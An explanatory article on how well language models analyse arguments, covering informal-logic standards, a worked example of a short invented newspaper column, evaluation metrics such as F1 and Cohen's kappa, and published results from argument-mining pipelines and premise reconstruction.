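# How well language models assess arguments: structure, fallacies and quality in long texts

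## What informal logic looks for in an argument

Informal logic is the study of reasoning as it occurs in public debate, teaching, law, medicine and ordinary conversation. The field took its present shape in the 1970s, when Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair of the University of Windsor in Ontario published a textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*, and started the newsletter that later became the field's journal. Its teachers train students to take an editorial or a speech, find the claim that the writer wants accepted, set out the reasons for it, and judge how good those reasons are. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the same. Judging how well a model does this requires a standard for doing it well, and logicians have not fully agreed on one.

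In formal logic, an argument is deductively valid if its premises (the reasons) cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Few everyday arguments meet that standard as stated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informal Logic*, a forecast of heavy rain for the afternoon is the reason for taking an umbrella to work. The forecast is a good reason even though it may turn out wrong, so calling the argument "invalid" would be correct but unhelpful.

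Validity does not guarantee a good argument either, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion". The encyclopedia's example is the inference that a weight-loss pill must work miracles because Dr. Oz, a television personality, says so. Adding "if Dr. Oz says it, it must be true" makes the argument valid but no better. Some logicians still recommend adding such a premise because it makes the doubtful assumption explicit. This moves the doubt from the inference to the premise, which someone still has to judge.

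An argument can support its conclusion without proving it, and there are several kinds of such support. In a murder trial, a witness, a ballistics report and a threatening e-mail may each leave room for doubt but together make guilt likely. Doctors and scientists argue from a set of facts to the hypothesis that best explains them, which looks like a formal error (affirming the consequent) but is often sound practice. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), called arguments outside the reach of formal proof "substantial". Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Toulmin, restate his view that most arguments are substantial and that purely formal criteria are not enough to assess them.

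In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) point out that tasks such as finding the premises in a text don't specify what should count as an argument or which criteria to judge it by. They argue that without an explicit scheme, a model's answers can be inconsistent and hard to compare across documents.

### A column in seven sentences

The newspaper column below is an invention, with a label on each sentence.

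> (S1) The council should close the old town to cars. (S2) Cars cause most of its air pollution. (S3) Shop takings rose in the next town after its council banned cars.
>
> (S4) Our shopkeepers object that they could not receive deliveries. (S5) In other words, they want motorists to rule every street, which is absurd.
>
> (S6) No one has given a reason against the closure. (S7) So it should go ahead.

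On its own, S5 is a fair enough remark about people who want motorists to rule every street. The fault shows only when S5 is read with S4. The shopkeepers were worried about deliveries, and the columnist replaced their objection with a sillier one that is easier to dismiss. S6 could also be true on its own, but it is false here because the shopkeepers gave a reason two sentences earlier, in the previous paragraph. A reader who has forgotten S4 by the time they reach S6 can't catch either fault. S4 is easy to remember in a seven-sentence text, but in an hour-long speech the objection and the denial that anyone objected may be forty minutes apart.

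Johnson calls the premises and the conclusion they support an argument's illative core, and the part where the arguer deals with objections and rival views its dialectical tier. The columnist needs both. S1 to S3 form a passable core, but the column handles objections and rival views badly.

### Premises, support and attack

In logic, an argument consists of premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. Words such as "so", "since" and "because" often mark an inference, as "so" does in S7, but they are unreliable. "Because" may introduce an explanation instead of a premise, and writers leave such words out when they think the connection is obvious, as the columnist does between S1 and S2.

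S1 and S7 state the same conclusion. An analyst who treated them as two might use one to support the other, and the column's conclusion would then seem to support itself. Pirozelli and colleagues rule this out by allowing no loops in their diagrams, because a premise that rests on its own conclusion gives no independent justification.

S2 and S3 are *convergent* premises because each separately supports the conclusion. If the next town's figures were wrong, the air pollution would still count. *Linked* premises support a conclusion only in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer", which needs the further premise that George is not very strong. The distinction affects how we judge an argument, because refuting one linked premise leaves the other unable to support the conclusion, while refuting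 one convergent premise removes only part of the support. The terms are also easy to confuse. Pirozelli and colleagues define them in the usual way but then, in a diagram caption, use "convergent" for premises that work jointly.

The argument about George is an enthymeme, an argument with an *unstated premise*. The step from S2 to S1 is another, because it assumes that cleaner air is worth some restriction on traffic. The analyst has to judge how much to add. Under the principle of charity, the analyst prefers the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible, which often means adding the weakest premise that will connect the parts. "The council should do whatever reduces pollution" would connect S2 to S1, but it would also commit the council to shutting the bakery. "Cleaner air is a strong reason to restrict traffic" also connects them and is easier to defend.

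Attacks come in two forms, which Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate with the argument "The lawn is wet; therefore it rained." A *rebuttal* denies a claim or premise, for example by replying that the lawn isn't wet. An *undercut* accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows from it, for example by replying that the sprinkler ran overnight. In the column, S4 is a rebuttal because it gives a reason to reject S1 itself. The column contains no undercut, but a reader could offer one by saying that the next town opened a railway station in the same month. That reader would accept that takings rose but dispute what the rise shows.

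With the unstated premises in square brackets, the tree looks like this:

- **Main claim:** the council should close the old town to cars (S1, repeated as S7)
  - *supported by* S2, cars cause most of the pollution [cleaner air is a strong reason to restrict traffic]
  - *supported by* S3, takings rose in the next town [the ban caused the rise, the two towns are alike, and better trade is a reason for a ban]
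  - *supported by* S6, no one has given a reason against [a proposal with nothing against it should go ahead]
  - *attacked by* S4, shops could not receive deliveries [the shops need deliveries by road]
    - *attacked by* S5, the shopkeepers want motorists to rule every street

Each bracketed premise is linked to the sentence beside it, and the branches converge on the main claim. The line from S5 to S4 shows that the columnist meant S5 as an attack on S4, even though the attack fails.

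Competent analysts could disagree about two further lines in the drawing. A charitable reader may take S6 to mean that no one has given a *good* reason, in which case S5 becomes the ground for S6, and S6 fails if S5 does. And if shops in the next town sold more after the ban, goods presumably reached them somehow, so S3 also bears on S4, though the columnist never says so. Adding that line makes the drawing an argument graph instead of a tree, because S3 then bears on two other components.

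### Standards for judging the parts

**Toulmin's model** divides an argument into six parts. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains them with Toulmin's own example, in which the *claim* is that Harry is a British subject. The *datum* is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* is the general rule that licenses the step from datum to claim, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a *qualifier*, here "presumably". If a listener doubts the warrant, the nationality statutes provide its *backing*. *Rebuttals* are exceptions to the rule: Harry's parents may have been aliens, or he may have become an American. Such an exception blocks the step to the claim without disputing the datum, so Toulmin's "rebuttal" is closer to an undercut than to a rebuttal in the sense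 above.

In S3, the datum is the rise in takings, and the warrant is roughly that a car ban will generally affect trade in one town as it did in a similar town nearby. Writing the warrant down makes its lack of backing plain. The layout is less help in deciding how much backing would be enough, because Toulmin thought the standard varies by field. For example, taxonomy backs the warrant that a whale will be a mammal, while statutes back the warrant about Bermudans. Hitchcock and Verheij report the complaint that on this view nobody outside a field could object to its standards, along with several attempts to defend Toulmin against it. They also note that he preferred to treat the link between datum and claim as a licence to infer rather than a hidden premise. In a diagram, this choice determines whether an objection to the link attaches to a node or to the line between two nodes.

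Authors differ more in their vocabulary than in their ideas. According to Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024), in *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Toulmin's datum is what others call a premise, and his warrant resembles the major premise in the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton. They also sampled 100 documents that mention Toulmin from a collection of web text often used to train language models. They found that 21 contained an argument broken down in his style, so many models have probably been trained on examples of the method.

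**Johnson and Blair's test** consists of three questions. Are the premises *acceptable*, meaning true or at least reasonable to rely on in the setting? Are they *relevant*, so that they give the conclusion any support at all? Are they *sufficient*, so that they give it enough? S6 is not acceptable, because S4 makes it false. S5 is not relevant as a reply to S4, because the absurdity of motorists ruling every street has no bearing on whether a van can reach the butcher. The test is convenient for labelling because it gives a verdict on each part, but most of the difficulty is in judging sufficiency, which the test provides no way to measure. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, written after thirty years of criticism, Blair still finds a place for the three criteria, though "in much-modified roles".

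**Argumentation schemes** are common patterns of plausible reasoning, each with a standard list of critical questions. In an argument from expert opinion, the premises are that E is an expert in the field proposition A belongs to and that E asserts A, and the conclusion is that A is true. *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) lists six critical questions for this scheme: how credible E is as an expert, whether E's field is the right one, what E actually asserted, whether E is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether E has evidence. Walton and two co-authors published a compendium of 96 schemes in 2008.

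An argument that fits a scheme and has no defect of its own creates a presumption, which means that the listener should accept the conclusion for the time being and anyone who objects has the burden of proof. Asking a critical question shifts the burden back to the arguer. The questions cover only the usual ways in which an argument of that type goes wrong, so, as Godden and Walton acknowledge, an argument may pass all of them and still be bad. Schemes are useful for checking a single step, such as the one from S3 to S1, but less useful for S6, where the fault is a false statement about the discussion so far.

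**The pragma-dialectical rules** cover the conduct of the discussion itself. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed the theory in Amsterdam, imagined two parties who want to resolve a disagreement reasonably, and they defined a fallacy as a breach of any rule for doing so. ICAR's *Rules*, a page from a French language-research laboratory, gives the ten rules in their 2004 wording. In shorter form:

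1. *Freedom:* nobody may prevent another party from advancing a standpoint or questioning one.
2. *Obligation to defend:* whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request.
3. *Standpoint:* an attack must concern a standpoint that the other party really advanced.
4. *Relevance:* a defence must consist of argument that bears on the standpoint.
5. *Unexpressed premise:* nobody may foist unstated premises on the other party or disown their own.
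6. *Starting point:* nobody may falsely present something as agreed, or falsely deny that it is.
7. *Validity:* reasoning that a party presents as formally conclusive must be logically valid.
8. *Argument scheme:* any other reasoning is conclusive only if it applies an appropriate scheme correctly.
9. *Concluding:* a party whose defence was inconclusive may not maintain the standpoint, and a party who has met a conclusive defence may not maintain the doubt.
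10. *Language use:* nobody may use unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording, or deliberately misinterpret the other party.

S5 breaks rule 3, and also rule 10 if the columnist misread the shopkeepers on purpose. S7 breaks rule 9 because the columnist maintains the standpoint without answering the objection about deliveries. Both faults lie in how the columnist treats an opponent, so an analyst who looks only at premises and conclusion can easily miss them. The rules are of little use for judging a lone factual premise such as S2, which has to be checked against measurements of the air.

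The theory also divides an ideal discussion into four stages: confrontation, opening, argumentation and conclusion. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) used these stages to criticise a chatbot's reply. Posing as a child, they asked ChatGPT how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT listed tactics without asking about the child's age or reasons or offering a counterargument, and they judged the reply inadequate at every stage. They present this one exchange as an illustration and make no claim about models in general.

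### Where the standards disagree: S3

S3 can be read as an argument from analogy: the next town is like ours and its trade improved after a ban, so a ban would help our shops. On the scheme account, S3 creates a presumption in favour of the closure, because nobody has yet pointed to a difference between the towns or another cause for the rise in trade. The presumption lasts until somebody does. Under Johnson and Blair's test, an analyst can judge S3 without waiting for an objection. The evidence comes from one town, with no figures and no comparison with places that still allowed cars. It is relevant but not sufficient, so S3 fails as it stands.

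Godden and Walton would not draw the contrast so sharply. In their view, the critical questions derive from the three criteria, and each question checks acceptability, relevance or sufficiency for one type of argument. They also hold that a presumptive argument gives sufficient grounds for *provisional* acceptance when no reasons to the contrary are known. But they concede to the philosopher Robert Pinto that an argument with an unacceptable premise or a bad warrant creates no presumption, whatever pattern it fits. So a strict user of schemes might reject S3 too.

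The theoretical difference is therefore smaller than it looks, but it can still decide the label. An annotator told to look for unanswered objections will probably pass S3, while one told to judge whether the evidence is sufficient will probably fail it. Whether a model is marked correct for calling S3 weak can therefore depend on which instructions the annotators followed.

### How researchers score a judge

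Researchers test a model by comparing its output with reference labels, usually from human annotators, and scoring the match. Suppose a teacher marks two of seven sentences, S5 and S6, as faulty, while a model marks S3, S5, S6 and S7.

*Precision* is the share of the model's marks that the teacher also made: two out of four, or 0.5. *Recall* is the share of the teacher's marks that the model found: two out of two, or 1. The *F1 score* combines them as a harmonic mean,

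F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model gains little by marking everything. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes. For the class "sound", the model passed S1, S2 and S4. The teacher agreed with all three (precision 1) but had passed five (recall 0.6), so F1 is 0.75 and macro-F1 comes to 0.71.

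A model that passes every sentence shows why simple accuracy is not enough. It agrees with the teacher on five sentences out of seven, as does the model above, so both have an accuracy of 71%. But the model that passes everything has an F1 of 0 for "faulty" and a macro-F1 of only 0.42. This difference between accuracy and macro-F1 matters because faults are rare in most texts.

*Chance-corrected agreement* addresses a similar problem for pairs of raters, who will agree fairly often even if they answer at random. Cohen's kappa is

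κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement follows from how often each rater uses each label. Put a second teacher in the model's place, with the same four marks. Observed agreement is 5/7, or 0.71. The first teacher marks two sentences in seven and the second four in seven, so chance alone would produce agreement of (2/7 × 4/7) + (5/7 × 3/7), or 0.47. Kappa is 0.46. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, which is what the lazy model gets. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups of raters, missing answers and graded scales.

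*Rank correlation* suits tasks that rank arguments by merit. Suppose a teacher ranks four letters about the column A, B, C, D, and a model ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's coefficient uses the differences in rank and comes to 0.8. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of letters. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both measures run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Neither is sensitive to the level of the marks, so a model that gives every letter two points too many can still score 1.

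### Why human agreement limits a score

The model's two "errors" in the example were S3 and S7. Johnson and Blair's test gives a reason to mark S3, and the concluding rule gives a reason to mark S7. So the kappa of 0.46 could reflect two competent teachers applying different standards. A model that copied the first teacher perfectly would still score 0.46 against the second.

Disagreement of this kind is normal in the field. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) surveyed 83 papers and identified two main hurdles: researchers mean many different things by quality, and people perceive it subjectively. One example is the claim, from an online debate about censoring *Huckleberry Finn*, that Twain captured the essence of everyday midwestern American English. The claim is relevant, but whether readers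 find it effective may depend on their background and on how explicit a logical connection they expect. There was also some disagreement in how the team sorted the papers. A second member reclassified 16 of them by research direction and chose the same main direction for 11.

A low score may therefore reflect a poor model or inconsistent labels, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. High scores can also mislead, because researchers often average the marks of many raters, which cancels out individual quirks. A model can then agree with the average more closely than any single rater does without being a better judge of arguments, since it may have learned the raters' shared tastes and mistakes. A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely humans agreed with each other on the same material.

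The limit depends on the question. Raters can settle whether S6 contradicts S4 by checking the text, so their labels should be nearly unanimous, and a kappa of 0.6 between a model and the raters would be poor. They can more easily disagree about whether one neighbouring town is enough evidence for a car ban, so on that question 0.6 might be about as high as the agreement between two careful people.

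## Turning a text into an argument tree

Researchers call the automatic version of this work argument mining. A system takes plain text and produces a diagram like the one drawn for the column, with a node for each component and a line for each support or attack. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (2026), a review of complete systems, describes longer and more varied texts as now feasible to analyse. Published scores on whole essays are lower than this suggests, partly because of how the systems are scored.

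### Four tasks, and how errors spread

Das, Vaibhav and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction*, divide the work into four tasks:

1. *Component identification* takes the text and returns a list of stretches, each with a start and an end.
2. *Component classification* takes those stretches and gives each a role, such as main claim, claim or premise.
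3. *Relation identification* takes the labelled components and returns the pairs in which one bears on the other.
4. *Relation classification* takes those pairs and labels each as support or attack.

Dividing a text into components is hard because a component need not be a whole sentence. In S4, the component could be the full sentence or only "they could not receive deliveries". S5 could be split into two components, one for what the shopkeepers want and one for the claim that this is absurd. Das and colleagues found that their system sometimes included openings such as "People might argue that" when the reference labels left them out, and each of these mismatches counted as an error.

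Finding the relations is harder still, because most pairs of components are unrelated. Seven components make 42 ordered pairs, but a tree that joins all seven has only six relations.

Errors in identifying components lead to errors in the links between them. A link counts as correct only if both of its ends are correct, so if a program gets 85% of components exactly right and its errors are independent, both ends will be right in about 72% of links. Errors in judging the relations can lower the share of correct links further. Missing a single component can also change what the rest of the diagram means. If the program misses S4, then S5 has nothing to attack, and S6 ("No one has given a reason against the closure") looks true.

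### The column, one question at a time

Pirozelli and colleagues' pipeline turns a text into an argument tree in twelve steps, several of them optional. The answers below are what a careful analyst would give, not the pipeline's output.

The model first lists the components and drops anything that plays no part in the argument. All seven sentences of the column stay. It then merges components that paraphrase one another, so S1 and S7 become one node. Merging is risky here because S5 opens with "In other words". If the model takes that phrase at face value, it will merge S5 with S4, and the diagram will omit the distortion of the shopkeepers' objection before anyone has checked for it. Next, the model rewrites each component to make sense on its own. For instance, "Its air pollution" in S2 becomes "the old town's air pollution".

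The model now picks the main conclusion, S1. The program sends the model the full text, the list of components and S1 as the target, and the model returns every component that supports or attacks the target, or 0 if there are none. For S1, it returns S2, S3 and S6 as supports and S4 as an attack. These four join a queue, and each becomes the target in turn. The model returns 0 for S2, S3 and S6, and S5 as an attack on S4. S5 then joins the queue, the model returns 0 for it, and the queue is empty after six questions.

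To prevent loops, the program considers only unvisited components. This also rules out links between components on the same level, so the program can't draw the possible link from S3 to S4. If any component is unattached at the end, the model processes it again to determine where it belongs. When unattached components support each other in a circle, the program merges them.

The model then labels the premises as linked or convergent. The column's three supports are convergent, so each keeps its own line, whereas linked premises would meet at an empty node. The model also identifies whether each attack targets a claim or an inference. S4 is a rebuttal and stays attached to S1. An undercut, such as the reply about the new railway station, would attach to the line between S3 and S1. The next section covers another optional step, supplying unstated premises.

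Finally, the program deletes any direct line between two components that a longer route also connects. If the model had linked S5 to both S4 and S1, the program would delete the line from S5 to S1. This usually removes clutter, but it can remove an argument. If an analyst added the line from S3 to S4 by hand before this step, S3 would reach S1 through S4, and the program would delete the direct line from S3 to S1, which is the argument the columnist actually made.

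Pirozelli and colleagues give two reasons for not asking a model for the whole tree at once. Language models often fail to maintain long-range structure and consistency when they generate everything in one pass, and the task is underspecified, so someone has to define what each step should produce. Asking about one claim at a time also keeps each question small. These reasons are plausible, but the team reports no comparison with a single prompt to the same model, so it is unclear how much the extra steps help.

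### Textbook arguments and student essays

The team first tested the program on 42 short arguments from a Brazilian textbook by Marcus Sacrini, who had drawn the reference diagrams. The arguments were on average about as long as the column. A colleague compared the program's diagrams with Sacrini's, ignoring small differences in wording. The program found the right main conclusion in 92.5% of cases, and its components matched Sacrini's with an F1 of 0.76. Some of the mismatches are debatable, because the program often merged two sentences with the same meaning that Sacrini had kept separate. It got 81% of links right, but this figure excludes arguments in which fewer than two components matched.

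Two other raters then scored the diagrams from 1 to 3. The averages ranged from 2.85 for linked and convergent premises to 2.96 for completeness. The 2.90 for undercuts is inflated because the scale gave full marks wherever an argument needed no undercut, and only eight arguments included one. If the other 34 all received a 3, the average for those eight was about 2.5.

The second test used two public corpora, or collections of labelled texts. One is the persuasive-essay corpus, which Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych describe in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016). It contains 402 student essays from an online forum, labelled for main claims, claims, premises, support and attack. The other, AbstRCT, contains abstracts of medical trials.

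The program did far worse here. On the essays, it scored 0.33 for finding components and 0.004 for finding links. On the abstracts, which are shorter, it scored 0.60 and 0.21. When the team supplied the reference components, the link score rose to 0.23 on the essays and 0.52 on the abstracts. Pirozelli and colleagues present the 0.52 as an improvement of almost 12 points over a parser from 2022, but that parser had to find the components itself, so the comparison unfairly favors the program.

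The team ran GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but doesn't say which produced the published scores. It also noticed that runs varied considerably, and suggests generating several diagrams and keeping the most coherent one.

### Producing the whole structure in one pass

The main alternative is to train a model to produce components, roles and relations together. In *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task* (2026, first presented in 2024), Kawarada, Hirao and colleagues trained models to copy out a text with labels added. In the column, the model would put S3 in brackets, followed by the word "premise", the word "support" and the full text of S1. Because the model sometimes miscopies, a separate program aligns its output with the original.

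The largest model tested has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its biggest gain over the 3-billion-parameter version was in identifying links between claims and the main claim, where F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.57. Those links can cross paragraphs, so a larger model seems to help with distant connections.

Das and colleagues have the model build the structure through small actions. It copies the text word by word and marks where each component opens and closes. Whenever a component closes, the model labels it and may link it to an earlier one. The model can therefore take into account the structure built so far when it makes each decision.

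The table gives results on the persuasive essays. A component counts as correct only if its boundaries and role are both right, and a relation only if it links the right components and has the right type.

| System | Input | Components (F1) | Relations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues, step by step | Whole essay | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| The same, with reference components supplied | Whole essay | 0.63 | 0.23 |
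| Kawarada and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo with 20 examples | Whole essay | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Kawarada and colleagues, trained 11-billion model | Whole essay | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Das and colleagues, trained model | Paragraph | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The table does not show that one pass is better than many steps, because the trained models had learned from hundreds of essays labelled under the same guidelines and the step-by-step program had seen none. GPT-4-turbo is the closer comparison, since it had only the examples in its prompt. Its component score rose from 0.49 with three examples to 0.56 with twenty, which suggests that some of its errors came from being unfamiliar with the corpus's conventions. None of these papers reports a fair test, which would give one model the same examples and compare a single prompt with a series of steps.

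According to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), fine-tuned language models (models given extra training on a particular task) now get the best results on the standard corpora, but it is hard to tell why a model assigned a particular relation.

Even a relation score of 0.63 leaves many trees wrong. Das and colleagues tested their system on whole chains of reasoning, in which one premise supports another that supports a claim. It recovered 46 of 130 chains with two links (35%) and 2 of 15 with three. The two-link result is about what the link score predicts, since a system that gets roughly six links in ten right should get both links of a pair right a little under 40% of the time. The score for finding links also fell with distance, from nearly 0.70 for neighbouring components to a little over 0.50 when seven others stood between them.

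Adding the support and attack labels lowers the system's score by only one point, but student essays contain few attacks, so a system can score well while learning little about them. The parts of the column that most need analysis, S4 and S5, are both attacks.

### Different corpora, different right answers

Trained models find argument components almost as well as people do, at least on one measure. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to mark claims and premises in raw text. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.878 on the persuasive essays, compared with a human upper bound of 0.886 reported by the corpus's creators.

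This macro-F1 averages five word-level labels, including one for words outside any component. Misplacing a boundary by one word therefore lowers the score only slightly, whereas under exact matching the whole component would be counted as missed. The 0.878 isn't comparable to the 0.80 in the table. When the team trained and tested models on a mixture of essays, web posts and US presidential debates, the best score fell to 0.78. Debates supply almost nine-tenths of the components in that mixture, so the lower score mostly reflects performance on debates.

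People agree less on the relations between an argument's components than on the components' boundaries. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education*, labelled 226 essays by Chinese high-school students. Cohen's kappa was 0.95 for boundaries and 0.68 for relations. Sacrini's textbook diagrams have no agreement figure because he was the only annotator.

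The corpora also differ in what they count as an argument. Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, had to convert 19 datasets to a common format before they could train one model on all of them. Three differences matter most for the scores in this section:

- **How much of the text belongs to a component.** About 28% of the words in the persuasive essays fall outside any component, as do 49% in the medical abstracts. In a corpus of public comments on US debt collection, known as CDCP, every word belongs to one, and each component is a full sentence.
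- **Which roles exist.** The essays have main claims, claims and premises. CDCP has facts, testimony, values, policies and references, and its two relations, reason and evidence, leave no way to record an attack.
- **What shape the diagram may take.** No component in the essays points to more than one other, while 160 do in CDCP. The model that scored 0.61 for relations on the essays scored 0.34 there.

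A diagram format can also leave out part of an argument. Savingy and Yun reproduce a short German text about sorting household waste. Its author admits that sorting is a nuisance, then replies that Germany produces far too much rubbish. The annotators treated the reply as an undercut, because the author still accepts the nuisance but denies that it is a good reason not to sort. In the diagram, an undercut is a line that ends on another line. Annotators using a format that allows lines only between components would have to record the reply as something else.

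### Wrong analysis or different convention?

A low score might therefore mean only that a program follows a different convention from the annotators. The results of Pirozelli and colleagues allow a partial test of this, starting with the boundaries. When they accepted any component that overlapped with the reference at a threshold of 0.6, the F1 for finding components in the essays rose from 0.33 to about 0.82. The program had found most of the components but placed their boundaries slightly differently.

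Boundary errors can't explain the program's poor link scores, though. Even when given the reference components, it scored only 0.23 on the essays, while the 2022 parser scored 0.56 without them.

Another convention might account for some of the difference. In the version of the essay corpus that Kawarada and colleagues used, a claim carries a "for" or "against" label instead of a link to the main claim, so the reference contains only 3,832 links, one for each premise. A program that also draws links from the claims, as the step-by-step pipeline does, could be penalised for every one of them. The corpus contains 2,257 claims, counting main claims, in 402 essays. If a program drew an unwanted link from all but one claim in each essay and got everything else right, it would have 1,855 surplus links, but its F1 would still be about 0.81, far above 0.23.

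The program and the annotators may also have read some essays differently, with both readings defensible. Elguendouze and colleagues found such cases in their own results. In one debate, a speaker calls something a strategy "that we've been working on for a couple of years". The annotators labelled this a claim and the model labelled it a premise, a label the researchers consider arguably better. They give a handful of examples but don't count all such cases, so we can't tell how much of the error rate these cases explain.

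Some low scores clearly reflect poor analysis. Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo pairs of components from the Chinese essays and asked how they were related. It scored about 0.28 at telling related pairs from unrelated ones. The test set had 392 related pairs and 2,039 unrelated ones, so a program that always answered "related" would score the same. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 applies a broader definition of a relation. That may be true, but a diagram that links nearly every component to every other would not help a reader.

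So the objection mostly holds for boundaries but is mostly wrong about links. The scores in this section may well understate what the best current models can do, because they come from older or smaller models. GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and the trained systems in the table use models with at most 11 billion parameters. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 on two standard datasets and found the GPT family ahead of Llama and DeepSeek, but classifying arguments is only part of building a tree from raw text.

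### Larger structures and human correction

Support and attack relations capture little of how the parts of a long text connect. Ren and colleagues use 14 types of relation instead. Ten of them connect components with different roles, such as an example that supports a claim or background that introduces one. The other four connect components with the same role and show whether one claim continues another, builds on it, contrasts with it or is a concession to it. In the column, S2 and S3 both support S1, but neither builds on the other.

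The finer labels are hard to predict. The best trained model scored 0.42 at deciding whether two components were related at all. It did slightly better on weaker essays (0.44) than on stronger ones (0.40), which the researchers attribute to the more complex structure of good writing. The test set had only about two dozen essays, so that difference could be chance.

The Centre for Argument Technology in Dundee is trying to model structure on a larger scale. Its announcement *Do LLMs Reason?* (2025) lists a paper on "macro-structures", which uses large and very large patterns of argument to represent complex reasoning in a text. The announcement includes no scores.

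Another approach lets people correct the model's diagram. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for lawyers, doctors and analysts who work with many documents at once. The system splits each document into segments, and a language model extracts argument components from each segment under Toulmin's six headings. The model then checks the warrants and whether the source text supports each piece of evidence. This record stays fixed, and the user builds an argument from it in a separate workspace. The model can suggest additions, which enter the workspace only if the user accepts them.

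In one demonstration, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds sixteen items in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from mouse studies. The case for the drug depends on the warrant that a benefit in mice will carry over to people, which none of the papers states. The system marks this warrant as inferred, and the researcher narrows her claim to mice.

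Vink and colleagues did not measure how accurately the system extracts arguments, so it is unclear how much a user would have to correct. A missing objection is also harder to notice than a wrong line, which is visible on the screen. If the model merged S4 with S5, a user would have to go back to the column to discover that the shopkeepers had complained about deliveries. The system makes this checking easier by linking each component to its source passage and showing where in a document it found arguments.

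Four professionals took part in guided demonstrations of about an hour each. They recognised the categories from their own work, but not all of them wanted a model to do the sorting. A consultant said that working through the documents was also how they came to understand them.

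## Supplying unstated premises and testing the inference

An argument tree records that the columnist offers S3 as a reason for S1, but not whether S3 is a good reason. The argument can fail even if every sentence in the tree is true. For example, takings may well have risen in the next town, but using that to argue for closing our own old town requires a premise the columnist never wrote.

Arguments often leave premises unstated. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write out the premises of 3,175 arguments, which came from debate handbooks, newspaper debates and other models. GPT-5.2 classified 41% of the premises as unstated. Most writers leave out what their readers already accept, but leaving a weak premise unstated can also keep readers from challenging it. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial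 Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) cites a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not object to contestable claims that a slogan only implied, but they objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims outright.

A charitable analyst might complete the step from S3 to S1 with "When a town much like ours has banned cars and its trade has improved, that counts in favour of a ban here." S3 then gives S1 some support, as long as the towns are alike. An uncharitable analyst might add "A council should copy any measure that was followed by higher takings in another town." Under that premise, the council would have to copy another town's roadworks if takings happened to rise after them, so the argument fails. Both analysts are reading the same text and disagree only about the premise the columnist left out.

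### Asking a model for the missing premise

One early method was to name a theory in the prompt. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues gave models an argument followed by the words "According to Toulmin model". GPT-4 named a claim, grounds and a warrant in at least 99% of its answers. When they asked it to explain the argument's logical steps instead, only 38% of the answers discussed those parts at all.

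The model first picks out the claim and the reasons. A program then turns each reason into a short argument for the claim and repeats the prompt to get a warrant for it. For the column, one of these arguments would read, "Shop takings rose in the next town after its council banned cars. Therefore, the council should close the old town to cars." The model doesn't see the rest of the text at this stage, so the shopkeepers' worry about deliveries can't influence the warrant.

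Two raters with a background in rhetoric judged warrants for 150 claim-reason pairs. They accepted 62% of GPT-4's warrants, 46% of the human-written ones and 26% of those from the open model Llama-2-70B. But the raters barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.24 for GPT-4's warrants and 0.18 for the human ones. They were instructed to judge only whether a warrant was relevant, non-trivial and necessary for the step, not whether the writer would have accepted it.

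People also disagree when they supply missing premises. In a 2016 study that Pastor and Oostdijk review, annotators wrote the premises freely, and their versions overlapped in only 32% of their words. Pastor and Oostdijk's own annotators answered the simpler question of whether a tweet left out a premise or conclusion, for 1,482 tweets on vaccines and immigration. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52. It had been close to zero in the first training round, and rose after annotators had to write out each premise and the conclusion. A model's premise can therefore differ from the reference and still be a fair reading.

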